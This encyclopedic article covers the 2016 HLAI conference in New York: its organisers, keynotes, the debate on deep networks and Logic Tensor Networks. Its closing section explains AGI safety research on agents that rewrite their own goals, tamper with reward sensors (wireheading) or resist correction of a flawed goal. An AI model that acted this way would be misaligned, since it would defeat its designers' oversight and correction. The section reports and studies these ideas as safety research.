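# The Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence, New York, 2016

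## What HLAI 2016 was and who organised it

The Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI) was a scientific meeting held at The New School, a university in lower Manhattan, from 16 to 19 July 2016. It consisted of two conferences and two workshops: the ninth conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-16), the seventh on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA 2016), the eleventh workshop on Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (NeSy'16) and the fourth on Artificial Intelligence and Cognition (AIC 2016). The four normally met separately. Hutter (2016), in *Last call for papers*, advertised the New York meeting as the first multi-conference on building machines that think at the human level and beyond. A second followed in Prague in 2018, without AIC. The computer science bibliography dblp lists no third in its entry *Joint Multi-Conference on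 Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI)*.

Human-level AI means a machine that matches human intelligence across the range of tasks people can do. A program that can only play chess would not qualify, even if it beat every living player. On HLAI's main page, the organisers treated the phrase as another name for "strong" AI and presented the four events as the major academic gatherings explicitly aimed at achieving it.

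### The four member series

The AGI conference began in 2008, partly in reaction to the narrowing of AI research. According to the preface by Steunebrink, Wang and Goertzel (2016) to *Artificial General Intelligence*, the volume of AGI-16 papers, the first AI researchers set out to replicate intelligence, found it immensely hard, and split into subfields that study narrow applications. The founders of the series wanted to return to the original goal and gave it a new name, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle many kinds of problem. IIIM (2016), an Icelandic research institute whose director spoke at the conference, contrasted AGI with ordinary AI research in terms of versatility and the wholeness of intelligence. AGI and human-level AI are closely related but not quite the same, since "general" describes breadth and "human-level" sets a standard of performance.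 The series does not prescribe a method, and the 2016 volume includes theorems about idealised learning agents as well as a paper on large networks of realistically modelled nerve cells.

BICA is less neutral about method. A cognitive architecture is a fixed overall design for a mind-like program. It specifies how memory, learning, reasoning and action fit together, and researchers then add the knowledge for a particular task. In work on the BICA 2016 programme, researchers working on an architecture called Sigma got it to recognise the individual sounds in fluent speech by adding only knowledge, without any new mechanism in the architecture itself. Another group used Soar, a different architecture, to run a tabletop robot that could learn the goal of a game or puzzle from a single example.

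Such a design is "biologically inspired" because its builders borrow from brains and animal behaviour. LIRIS, the French laboratory that hosted the website of the 2015 BICA conference, listed two uses for the resulting designs, as theoretical models in fields such as cognitive science and neuroscience and as controllers for robots, game characters and the like. These uses can conflict. People are prone to cognitive biases, so a faithful model of a person will sometimes reason badly, which suits a psychological theory but is a defect in a controller. One talk at BICA was about this conflict and how far three existing architectures could fall into human biases. Samsonovich and colleagues (2017), in *7th Annual International Conference on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures*, count the New York conference as the seventh in an annual series, which puts the first in about 2010.

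Of the four events, NeSy had held the most editions by 2016 and has the most technical subject. Neural networks learn from examples and tolerate noise, but what they learn is stored in numerical weights that are hard to read. Symbolic systems use explicit statements and rules of logic, so a person can follow their reasoning, but somebody usually has to supply the rules. Neural-symbolic AI combines the two in the hope that the strengths of each will make up for the weaknesses of the other, as NeSy's later website puts it. The topics in Logic List's *NeSy 2016*, the workshop's call for papers as sent to a mailing list of logicians, include putting symbolic knowledge into a network, getting a network to carry out logical inference, and extracting readable rules from a network after training. Much of this work does not need human-level AI as a goal, and the call also invited applications in fraud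 prevention and fault diagnosis.

AIC was the youngest series. ISPR's *Call* (2016), a reposting of the workshop's call for papers, dates the first edition to 2013 and describes a forum for AI inspired by human cognition. The exchange was meant to benefit both fields, with AI drawing designs from plausible models of how people think and cognitive science gaining working models on which to test its theories. This is very close to BICA's subject, and the call lists cognitive architectures among its topics, along with computational creativity, narrative and human-computer interaction. AIC 2016 was an official workshop of BICA 2016, and BICA labelled the Saturday sessions "BICA-AIC" in its timetable. The four "member events" were therefore not equal partners, and it would be about as accurate to count three, with AIC as a workshop of BICA.

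### Why 2016, and why New York

On HLAI's web page about the story behind the event, the organisers gave two reasons for a joint meeting. The first was the sixtieth anniversary of the summer project at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire that launched AI as a field in 1956. Many of the small group of researchers who met there hoped to recreate high-level intelligence by computation, and the members of HLAI saw themselves as the people still pursuing that hope. AIC's own call and the preface to the AGI-16 volume also mention the anniversary, so it was a shared theme and not one found only on the joint web page.

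The second reason was practical. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which Hutter's announcement calls the largest international AI conference, was in New York the week before. Gams (2016), in *IJCAI 2016*, reports 2,300 submitted papers and 1,700 participants between 9 and 15 July. Anyone who had flown in for IJCAI could stay on for HLAI by paying for a few more hotel nights. This probably influenced the choice of New York more than the Dartmouth anniversary, which was not in itself a reason to meet in Manhattan.

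In his call for papers, Hutter added a third consideration. He described a "constant stream" of successes in AI and said that a broader community than ever before was taking the quest for human-level systems seriously.

The organisers described their aims on the same HLAI page as "bridging the social and conceptual gaps" between people, groups and communities, and acting together towards a shared scientific goal. This implies that researchers with nominally the same goal had not been talking to one another much.

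### The organisers

Tarek R. Besold, of the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano in Italy, was general chair. The three members of the steering committee under him each had a tie to one of the larger series. Artur d'Avila Garcez of City University London sat on NeSy's programme committee, Ben Goertzel chaired the AGI conference, and Alexei Samsonovich of George Mason University edited the BICA proceedings. AIC had no representative on the steering committee, but one of its organisers, Antonio Lieto of the University of Turin, was on the advisory board. The board's other members were Pei Wang of Temple University, Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, Sashank Varma of the University of Minnesota, Antonio Chella of the University of Palermo and Ashok K. Goel of Georgia Tech.

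Two other groups ran the joint parts of the programme. Wang chaired a doctoral consortium, where PhD students present their research plans to senior scientists, and organised it with Besold, Chella, Kai-Uwe Kühnberger and Kristinn R. Thórisson. Brandon Rohrer of Microsoft and Daniel L. Silver of Acadia University organised the posters and demonstrations.

AGI-16 had its own officers. The volume that Steunebrink and colleagues edited lists Goertzel as conference chair, affiliated with the OpenCog Foundation and Hanson Robotics (HLAI's page lists him under his company, Novamente). Wang and Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, were programme chairs, responsible for selecting papers. José Hernández-Orallo was in charge of tutorials and workshops, and Rohrer handled the posters here too. The other members of the organising committee were Matthew Iklé and the local co-chair, Ed Keller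 of The New School.

Keller is the visible link between the meeting and its host. He and Goertzel also put on a one-day symposium at The New School directly after HLAI. Gary's Guide, an events listing, describes it as a collaboration between Keller's Center for Transformative Media and Humanity+, which advocates using technology to enhance human abilities. *One day, many ideas* (Dambrot, 2016) covered the symposium for a science news site. It was a separate event with its own sponsors and more speculative themes, including mind uploading.

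The AGI-16 programme committee had 52 members, and at least four of them worked on AGI safety, which means keeping a generally intelligent system from acting against its designers' intentions. Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that does mathematical research on the problem. Roman Yampolskiy, who also co-wrote one of the AGI-16 safety papers, was at the University of Louisville, and Bill Hibbard was at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The proceedings confirm all four affiliations. Committee members reviewed papers, so AGI-16 had referees who could judge safety work, though this is not evidence that the organisers set out to make safety a theme.

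The communities that HLAI aimed to bridge already overlapped in their committees. Besold was general chair of HLAI, an organiser of NeSy'16 and a reviewer for AGI-16. Kühnberger reviewed for both AGI-16 and NeSy'16. Chella advised HLAI, reviewed for AGI-16 and appears on AIC's provisional committee. Any gaps between the communities must have been mostly among less senior participants.

### How four events worked as one

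HLAI sold no tickets of its own. People registered for one of the member events, which also gave them access to the shared parts of the programme. For example, according to the call on the Logic List, a place at NeSy'16 cost £75 until 25 June and £125 after that (about $110 and $180 at the time), payable through City University London's online store. The fee covered the workshop, the keynote lectures indicated in its programme, and the HLAI reception and poster session on the evening of 17 July. The call did not list admission to the AGI or BICA talks as included.

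Each event also chose its own papers on its own schedule. AGI-16 closed submissions on 1 April and AIC on 10 April, while NeSy accepted full papers until 25 May. For the first time, NeSy also took two-page abstracts, until 20 June, so that people could report very recent results. AGI-16's selection is the best documented. Steunebrink and colleagues report 67 submissions, each sent to three members of the programme committee. They accepted 24 long papers and two short ones for talks, 39 per cent of submissions, and another ten as posters.

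The papers then appeared in four separate sets of proceedings over more than a year. The preface to the AGI-16 volume is dated July 2016. *Proceedings of the 11th International Workshop on Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (NeSy'16)* (Besold, Lamb and colleagues, 2016) went online that December, and *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Cognition* (Lieto, Bhatt and colleagues, 2017) followed in August 2017. No volume exists for HLAI as a whole, although the organisers planned to publish the doctoral proposals together.

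| Event | Edition | Days in New York | Proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-16 | 9th | 16–19 July | Springer, *Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence* 9782 |
| BICA 2016 | 7th | 16–19 July | Elsevier, *Procedia Computer Science* 88 |
| NeSy'16 | 11th | 16–17 July | *CEUR Workshop Proceedings* 1768 |
| AIC 2016 | 4th | 16–17 July | *CEUR Workshop Proceedings* 1895 |

(AIC's call for papers gives 17 and 18 July. The organisers later moved it a day forward.)

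The four events did share a registration desk, in the lobby of the University Center at 63 Fifth Avenue. The keynote lectures were joint sessions, and the doctoral consortium was open to anyone with a badge from any of the four. The reception combined posters from every event with demonstrations, for which the chairs invited anything from a Python script to "a sentient robot butler". BICA's published timetable for 19 July ends with an HLAI panel from 16:30 to 18:00, and it lists the AGI talks alongside BICA's own. But the two conferences ran in parallel for most of the last two days, so a BICA participant usually had to miss a BICA talk to hear an AGI one.

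Sponsorship followed the same pattern as registration. On HLAI's sponsors page, the organisers thanked supporters under separate headings for AGI, BICA and NeSy, but there was no heading for AIC or the joint event. The Artificial General Intelligence Society's *The Eighth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* lists the sponsors of the previous year's AGI meeting in Berlin, which may not have been the same as those in New York. They included the AI company GoodAI, Kurzweil AI, and the two organisations that Goertzel gave as his affiliations in 2016, Hanson Robotics and the OpenCog Foundation.

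No attendance figure for HLAI 2016 has been found in the organisers' pages or the proceedings. The AGI-16 volume contains 36 papers, whereas IJCAI, held the week before, had 2,300 submissions. This suggests that HLAI was far smaller, but attendance cannot be calculated from these figures.

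## The four days of talks, workshops and panels

HLAI 2016 opened on a Saturday with tutorials and small workshops and closed on Tuesday with a panel. AGI-16 held its own workshops on Sunday and its paper sessions on Monday and Tuesday, while BICA had events every day.

| Day | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 16 July | AGI tutorials; BICA symposium on narrative; doctoral consortium | AGI tutorials; NeSy; AIC | |
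| Sunday 17 July | Marcus keynote; AGI workshop on deep neural networks; BICA; NeSy; AIC | Aha keynote; AGI workshop on evaluation; BICA; NeSy | Joint reception, posters and demonstrations |
| Monday 18 July | Grossberg keynote; AGI talks; BICA | Laird keynote (probably); press conference; AGI talks; BICA | Banquet |
| Tuesday 19 July | AGI talks; BICA | AGI talks; BICA closing session; HLAI final panel | |

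Laird's keynote is missing from the timetable on EasyChair, a conference-management site. The most likely slot is the empty hour after Monday's lunch, the same time that Aha spoke on Sunday.

The four tutorials listed in BICA 2016's *Program for Saturday, July 16th* (2016) give a fair idea of how varied the AGI community was. One was about social and emotional robots and another about incremental machine learning. A third covered general reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of agents that learn from reward while assuming very little about their surroundings. The last introduced the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), Pei Wang's program for reasoning with too little knowledge and time.

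The doctoral consortium ran alongside the tutorials for 90 minutes before lunch. One of the students was Jordi Bieger, whose proposal, "Artificial Pedagogy", was about how to teach an AI. IIIM describes its emphasis as systems meant to reach or surpass human-level intelligence.

### The keynotes

HLAI 2016 announced four joint keynote speakers but gave a talk title for only one, Stephen Grossberg of Boston University. His subject was the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain why brain activity comes with experiences such as seeing red or feeling pain.

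Grossberg's answer rests on Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART), his account of how brains keep learning without overwriting what they already know. Signals from the senses activate a stored category, which sends back an expectation of what the signals should look like. If the signals and the expectation match well enough, they strengthen each other, and the activity lasts long enough for learning to happen, a state Grossberg calls resonance. If not, the brain tries another category or starts a new one.

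According to the abstract in BICA 2016's *Program for Monday, July 18th* (2016), ART predicts that "all conscious states are resonant states". Grossberg also said that the theory explains why some resonances are not conscious and why some brain activity is not resonant. He sorted the conscious resonances into those that support seeing, hearing, feeling and knowing, and cited data from healthy people and clinical patients.

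Even if the prediction is right, it may not solve the hard problem named in the title. The philosopher David Chalmers, who coined the term, defined the hard problem as what remains after science has explained all the mechanisms. ART could identify the brain states that accompany experience and still leave open why they feel like anything. Unconscious resonances add a difficulty, because something besides resonance must then make a state conscious. Grossberg's standard for success was that a model's properties should match those of the experience in detail. That is a demanding test for a theory of perception, but somebody persuaded by Chalmers would say that a model could pass it without explaining why there is any experience.

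Much less is known about the other three lectures. Gary Marcus, of New York University and the start-up Geometric Intelligence, spoke at nine on Sunday. Brandon Rohrer, speaking later that morning, recalled "nodding vigorously" at a point about adaptation in the lecture, then called for tests in which a machine faces a completely new task. The transcript has "Gary Martins", which must be Marcus. BICA 2016's *Program for Sunday, July 17th* (2016) lists David Aha of the US Naval Research Laboratory at two that afternoon but gives no title for his lecture. The other lecturer, John Laird of the University of Michigan, co-created Soar and co-wrote the BICA paper on the tabletop robot that used it.

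NeSy shared Marcus as a keynote speaker with the other events and also had its own, Léon Bottou of Facebook AI Research. ILLC's *11th International Workshop on Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2016), an announcement on a logic mailing list, also names two invited speakers, Andrea Passerini of the University of Trento and Thomas Trappenberg of Dalhousie University.

### Could deep neural networks lead to AGI?

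Half an hour after Marcus's lecture, AGI-16 held a two-hour workshop called "Can Deep Neural Networks solve the problems of artificial general intelligence?" A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. By then, deep networks outperformed older methods at recognising images and speech. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined such networks with a search through possible moves, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol.

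Leslie Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Stirling, saw from the abstracts that most of the speakers had taken the same side, and decided to argue for the other. In *Deep neural networks*, Smith (2016) first conceded that ordinary networks, in which signals travel only forwards from input to output, could be useful components of an AGI but would "not really" solve its problems. Smith then asked how much one could add to them before the name stopped applying.

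The list of additions was long:

- **Time.** The usual networks treat each input separately, whereas an AGI has to act in a changing world. Connections that loop back, or units that communicate in timed pulses as nerve cells do, would help.
- **Preprocessing.** Brains do a lot of work on sensory signals before they reach the cortex. Ben Goertzel had criticised deep networks for being brittle, and Smith blamed this mainly on the lack of such work on visual input.
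- **Richer units.** Real neurons are far more complicated than artificial ones, and some release chemicals that alter connections throughout their neighbourhood. Smith did not know how much of this matters for intelligence.
- **Width.** Some networks spread a few inputs over a very large number of units, much as the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in the timing of movement, appears to do.

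Smith argued that, with all these included, a human brain is itself a deep neural network, and people can reason logically. Such networks were therefore "the only show in town" for robust, animal-like intelligence. This argument is weak because it rests mostly on its definition. If brains count as deep neural networks, then some deep neural network can obviously be intelligent, but this has little bearing on the technology that the other speakers doubted, and Smith had already agreed with them about that.

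In *Deep learning for AGI* (2016), Cosmo Harrigan made a more practical case by surveying about two years of research. Harrigan started with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable explanation of its observations and then plans for the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so practical methods have to approximate it, and Harrigan presented deep learning as one of these.

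Much of the survey dealt with commonly raised weaknesses. Early game-playing networks failed when a reward came only after a long series of actions. Researchers had since given networks internal goals and a drive to explore, and one such system did very well on a game at which the original had failed. Other groups had attached a memory to a network so that it could learn from a few examples. One network learned to represent and execute small programs and was perfectly accurate after eight training examples, while a conventional network needed many more. Harrigan expected hybrid systems, including cognitive architectures with deep networks as parts, and thought future networks would look very different from those of 2016.

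The next speaker, Rohrer, wanted an "inflammatory conversation". In *Deep neural networks can't make AGI*, he asked only whether a system could do everything a person can, not what goes on inside it. He said that deep learning finds patterns and could plausibly get from raw pixels to symbols, a step that many AGI researchers took for granted. He then named four things it did badly.

Deep networks had trouble switching context and planning. A self-driving car trained in the United States would need more than a five-minute lesson before it could drive in Britain. Networks beat people at Atari games in which the current screen determines the best move, but were "awful" at games that called for a series of actions. Go and chess programs planned using tree search, which is not a neural network. Rohrer knew of ways around the problem, but no general one that used only deep networks. Harrigan's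 example does not refute this, because it was a success on a particular game.

The third weakness was generalisation. An image network can recognise a cat anywhere in a picture because neighbouring pixels are related in the same way everywhere. This regularity does not help it find things that look different but are alike in some other respect, and the readings from a robot's cameras, range sensors and microphones do not form a meaningful grid. Finally, Rohrer thought networks adapted poorly, and proposed measuring adaptability by having a person and a computer each play ten games of chess and then play each other. A program that needs millions of games to become a champion would probably lose.

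Pei Wang's doubts were about the nature of learning. His paper with Xiang Li, in the AGI-16 volume edited by Steunebrink and colleagues, contrasts function approximation with self-organisation. Function approximation means learning from examples a rule that turns inputs into the right outputs, as when a network learns to label photographs. Somebody chooses the task beforehand, and training can stop when the outputs are good enough. A self-organising system like NARS keeps rearranging its knowledge as experience comes in, and has no single function to converge on. If general intelligence needs this kind of learning, greater accuracy on fixed tasks will not produce it. Harrigan's networks with memory partly address this concern, since they could take in new examples after their main training.

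By late 2026, Rohrer's doubts about planning and changing context look largely out of date. Systems built around deep networks often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Smith's conclusion has lasted better than his reasons for it, because the successful networks still use simple units rather than realistic neurons. The ten-game chess match remains a hard test, since these systems train on far more material than any person could read in a lifetime.

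### Measuring progress

The afternoon workshop, "Environments and evaluation for AGI", was about how to recognise progress towards AGI. Kristinn R. Thórisson co-organised it, and Julian Togelius, known for research on AI and games, was the invited presenter. A test of general intelligence is hard to design because researchers can build a narrow program for almost any task they know in advance. Thórisson also gave a conference talk arguing that AI needs a theory of tasks, a systematic way to describe and compare what people ask machines to do.

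The same worry came up at the other events. At NeSy, Özgür Yilmaz, Artur d'Avila Garcez and Daniel L. Silver proposed a common dataset for their field. A BICA talk on the Monday described a test related to the Turing test and set in a simple video game. An artificial character passes if a human player prefers it to a human rival as a trustworthy partner. Another talk compared Turing tests with grand challenges and "cognitive decathlons". Researchers pursuing human-level AI had no agreed way to tell who was closest to it. These proposals measure quite different abilities, so a system could do well on one and fail the rest.

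### Logic Tensor Networks

The NeSy workshop covered the step from raw data to symbols that Rohrer had talked about. dblp's *NeSy@HLAI 2016* (2016) lists five long papers and two short ones. One of the long papers, *Logic Tensor Networks* by workshop co-organiser Luciano Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, presents a method that researchers are still extending ten years later.

A Logic Tensor Network (LTN) gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, whereas in ordinary logic a statement is either true or false. Training a network involves making many small adjustments and checking whether each one helps. This is difficult when statements can only be true or false, but with degrees of truth, a small adjustment can make a rule slightly truer.

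Take the rule "everyone who smokes has cancer", which is false as medicine but simple as logic. The LTN first represents each person as a list of numbers. One small neural network takes such a list and returns the degree to which "smokes" is true of the person, and another does the same for "has cancer". A formula then combines the two scores. The 2016 version used the fuzzy logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, as *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) notes. In that logic, if "smokes" has the value *a* and "has cancer" the value *b*, then "if smokes, then has cancer" has the value 1 − *a* + *b*, with a ceiling of 1. Here are some invented scores for three people:

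| Person | Smokes | Has cancer | If smokes, then has cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Carla | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The rule is about everyone, so the LTN has to turn the last column into one number. A plain average gives 0.8. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) includes a formula that penalises large exceptions more heavily. One version squares each person's shortfall from 1 (0.5, 0.1 and 0), averages the squares, takes the square root and subtracts the result from 1, which gives about 0.71.

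Training then changes the networks to raise the score. Ann is the main exception to the rule. If her value for "has cancer" rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the rule becomes 0.8 true of her and the overall score goes up to about 0.87. Lowering her value for "smokes" would also raise the score. But if the data include the fact that Ann smokes, the LTN must also satisfy that statement, and lowering the value would make it less true. Training therefore adjusts the networks to satisfy all the facts and rules together as well as possible.

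Serafini and d'Avila Garcez tested the method on a similar example, with 14 people in two groups of friends. The network had information about cancer for only one group and had to infer it for the other. Some of the smokers in the first group did not have cancer, which in ordinary logic contradicts the rule that smokers get cancer. An LTN can still use the rule by treating it as mostly true.

The method has limits. Without any facts about who smokes, the network could make the rule perfectly true by classifying everyone as a non-smoker. In a related failure, which researchers call a "reasoning shortcut", a system satisfies its rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its symbols. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) is an introduction to this problem and covers LTNs among other methods. People also have to write the rules, and *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* points out that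 an LTN does not produce a readable formula at the end of training. LTNs therefore do little for NeSy's aim of extracting rules from networks.

Researchers have since changed LTNs to multiply degrees of truth by default, where the 2016 version used Łukasiewicz's formulas, which makes the whole calculation easier to train. They have used LTNs to interpret images, predict diabetes and detect intrusions on small satellites. Two projects from March 2026 apply the method to records of business processes. One, on process monitoring, uses loan applications as its example and trains a network to satisfy both the recorded outcomes and a set of logical rules. The other, *Neuro-Symbolic Process Anomaly Detection*, starts from a network that has already learned to reproduce sequences of events, and adds expert rules about how those sequences should go.

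The original design treats its examples as unrelated, which is awkward for anything that unfolds over time. Rinaldi and Serafini's *sLTN* (2026) addresses this with a structural version, which, according to *Predicate Neuron* (2026), can express constraints on the order of inputs and the relations between them. *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (November 2026) extends the method to reasoning about time. The idea has lasted, but it has mostly been used in the specialised applications that the founders of the AGI series wanted to look beyond.

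### The last two days

The 26 papers AGI-16 accepted for talks filled five sessions on Monday and Tuesday. The first session was on theoretical issues, and BICA 2016's *Program for Tuesday, July 19th* (2016) lists the themes of the last three as universal induction, reinforcement learning, and architecture and systems.

Garrett Katz and Di-Wei Huang, PhD students at the University of Maryland, won the prize for best student paper with "Imitation Learning as Cause-Effect Reasoning", written with Rodolphe Gentili and James Reggia. According to the University of Maryland's *Garrett Katz and Di-Wei Huang Win Best Student Paper at AGI 2016* (2016), a person demonstrates a simple task in a virtual world, and the robot works out what the person was trying to achieve. It can then reach the same goal in the real world, even if objects have moved and it needs different movements. This is close to the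 adaptation that Rohrer found missing in deep networks, and the students achieved it by adding explicit reasoning about causes.

A BICA talk described extending a six-legged robot's walking controller, modelled on stick insects, so that the robot could cope with losing a leg. When the robot faces an unfamiliar problem, it tries out possible behaviours on an internal model of its body before it moves. Antonio Lieto and colleagues also addressed the division between symbols and networks. They proposed "conceptual spaces", a framework by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, as a common language between the two. The framework represents concepts geometrically, so that a typical bird lies nearer the centre of the region for birds than an unusual one.

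BICA also devoted much of Monday afternoon to consciousness. Reggia, who had supervised the two prize-winners, reviewed the features of computer models that might accompany conscious thought. In a parallel session, researchers presented robots and simulations built from what they called consciousness modules. One group reported that its simulation had developed a form of "self-cognition" by learning to stop imitating others. Such results show that a program can distinguish its own behaviour from another's, but they are weak evidence that it experiences anything, for the reason Chalmers gave about brains.

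The communities came back together for the final HLAI panel in room U100, where Grossberg had spoken the day before. The programme does not list the panel's topic or panellists.

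## AI safety and ethics at the meeting

Several AGI-16 papers, including the winner of the best-paper prize, were about safety, but no session title in the published HLAI 2016 timetables mentions it. The EasyChair and BICA timetables omit the title of the second session of AGI talks, on Monday afternoon.

Safety had been more visible the year before. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* for the 2015 meeting in Berlin lists a session called "Motivation and Safety", with four talks, including one on raising a "safe baby AGI" and another on inferring human values. Goertzel also led a two-and-a-half-hour workshop there on the socioeconomic implications of AGI.

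The change in session titles does not mean that the subject had shrunk. Four of the 36 papers in the AGI-16 volume are about safety, narrowly defined as how to control an AGI or how such a system would treat its own goals, rewards or survival. According to dblp's *AGI 2016*, three of them open the volume, and the fourth is about containment. A broader definition would add a MIRI paper on mathematical uncertainty, which MIRI studied for the sake of safety. Neither count includes a paper on growing self-improving systems or one on assessing whether an AI is conscious.

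All five safety papers were probably given as talks. The two short papers come 25th and 26th in the volume, which suggests that the editors put the 26 talks before the ten posters. In that case, almost a fifth of the talks were about safety.

The three opening papers came from Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University, and Tom Everitt, one of Hutter's PhD students, co-wrote all of them. A June 2016 MIRI newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's website called them "AI alignment papers". According to the newsletter, the prize-winner came out of a MIRIx workshop, one of the independently run research meetings that MIRI supported. Everitt's slides, *Controlling Arbitrarily Intelligent Systems* (2016), cover that paper and a second one. They are dated Tuesday 19 July, so both talks were probably part of that morning's session on reinforcement learning.

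### Would an agent rewrite its own goals?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) won the best-paper prize for *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They started from the idea that a sufficiently capable machine will probably find some way to alter itself. It might edit its source code, or damage its own computer, as a Mars rover could by running into a rock. Keeping a very intelligent system from discovering such options would be hard, so they looked for a design that would give it no incentive to use them.

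In 2008 Steve Omohundro had argued that agents would mostly avoid changing their own goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self has the same one. Everitt and colleagues gave an example of an agent that does change its goal. The agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. It finds a bug that lets it type a command instead, and replaces its goal with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. It then has no reason to play chess, and only needs to stop anybody from changing the goal back.

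Whether an agent would do this depends on how it values its future. In their model, the agent acts, observes the result and acts again. A policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses an action, given everything that has happened so far. A utility function, *u*, gives each history a score between 0 and 1. A discount factor, γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. For an agent that cannot change itself, the value of an action is

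*Q* = E[*u* + γ*V*]

Here *u* is the score after the next observation, *V* is the value of continuing from there, and E is the average over the observations the agent considers possible, weighted by their probability.

At every step, an agent that can modify itself chooses both an action in the world and its next policy or utility function. There are three ways it could value the same action. A hedonistic agent evaluates the future using the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but does not account for how a modification will change its behaviour. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and correctly predicts how it will behave after the change.

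Some invented numbers for the chess player show the difference. Suppose γ is 0.9, so a constant score of *c* at every step is worth 10*c* in total. The agent averages 0.6 per move if it keeps trying. It can make its next move and keep its goal, or make the same move and also switch its goal to "always 1". After a switch it plays carelessly and scores only 0.1 per move by the original goal.

| Agent | Value of an action | Keep the goal | Switch to "always 1" |
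|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[*u*′ + γ*V*(π′, *u*′)] | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Ignorant | E[*u* + γ*V*(π, *u*)] | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Realistic | E[*u* + γ*V*(π′, *u*)] | 6.0 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent switches because it expects a perfect 1 forever. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the present move and 0.9 × 1.0 for the careless play that follows, a total of 1.5, so it keeps its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference between switching and keeping its goal, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties.

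Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that, for a certain kind of agent, at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification, but this left open that another optimal policy does. In their main theorem, Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is essentially non-modifying. The agent may still rewrite its code, for example to run faster, as long as the new version does equally well by the original goal in the situations it actually reaches. They did not add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function because that would have required a way to distinguish useful rewrites from harmful ones, and the penalty turned out to be unnecessary.

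The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's first policy is exactly optimal given its beliefs. No real machine could compute such a policy in a complicated world.
- Observations depend on what the agent does in the world and not on how it has modified itself. This excludes, for instance, an operator who pays the agent to rewrite its code.
- Utility functions likewise score events in the world and ignore the modifications themselves.
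- The agent can change its policy or its utility function, but the model does not let it tamper with its beliefs.

Another simplification in the model is that the agent can make any modification at any moment, which is more than a real system could do. This strengthens the result, because a realistic agent still does not misuse the ability.

"Safe" here means only that the agent keeps the goal it started with. If the designers got that goal wrong, a realistic agent has a reason to preserve the mistake, and perhaps to resist correction. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, which appears in the same MIRI newsletter, covers the related problem of people interrupting an agent. A designer would need an agent that both keeps its goal and can be safely interrupted, and it is not obvious that these two properties are compatible.

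The assumption of perfect optimality has attracted the most direct criticism. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents with the Ability to Self-Modify* (2021), Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak showed that if an agent sometimes chooses slightly worse actions, being able to modify itself can make its performance deteriorate exponentially. A small mistake may produce a somewhat worse successor, which then chooses its own successor. Errors in the agent's goal, its model of the world or its discount factor did not compound in the same way. Since every real system sometimes chooses actions badly, the theorem is better read as a guide to which value function to use than as a guarantee.

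### Faking the reward

An agent that leaves its goals alone may still tamper with the information it receives. A reinforcement learner tries to get as much reward as possible, and if it can reach the sensor that reports the reward, the easiest way may be to make the sensor always show the maximum. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated the pleasure centres of their own brains through wires.

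Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that an agent treat reward as evidence about its goal rather than as the goal itself. The agent starts out unsure which utility function its designers have in mind. It uses each reward to learn about that function, which it tries to maximise. This alone does not remove the incentive to tamper with the reward sensor, because tampering could give the agent favourable evidence about the true utility function.

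They therefore allowed the agent to take an action only if the rewards it expects to see match those predicted by its beliefs about the true utility function. Suppose an agent assigns a 50 per cent chance to its designers wanting the windows open. If it opens them and leaves the sensor alone, it should expect a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half. If it also jams the sensor at 1, it expects a 1 for certain. That does not match its beliefs, so the rule forbids jamming the sensor. Genuine evidence can raise or lower the agent's estimate, but the agent cannot expect it to do either on average, which removes the incentive to fake evidence.

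The method is attractive because nobody has to list forbidden tricks. But the agent must understand its own sensors. If it did not realise that an action would jam a sensor, it would see no disagreement and might then believe the false readings. The designers also have to give the agent sensible initial beliefs about what they might want, which is much of the original problem.

Everitt and Hutter returned to the subject with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They distinguished tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information it receives. One of their solutions to reward function tampering was an agent that plans using its current reward function even if it could change that function. This is much the same idea as the realistic agent of 2016.

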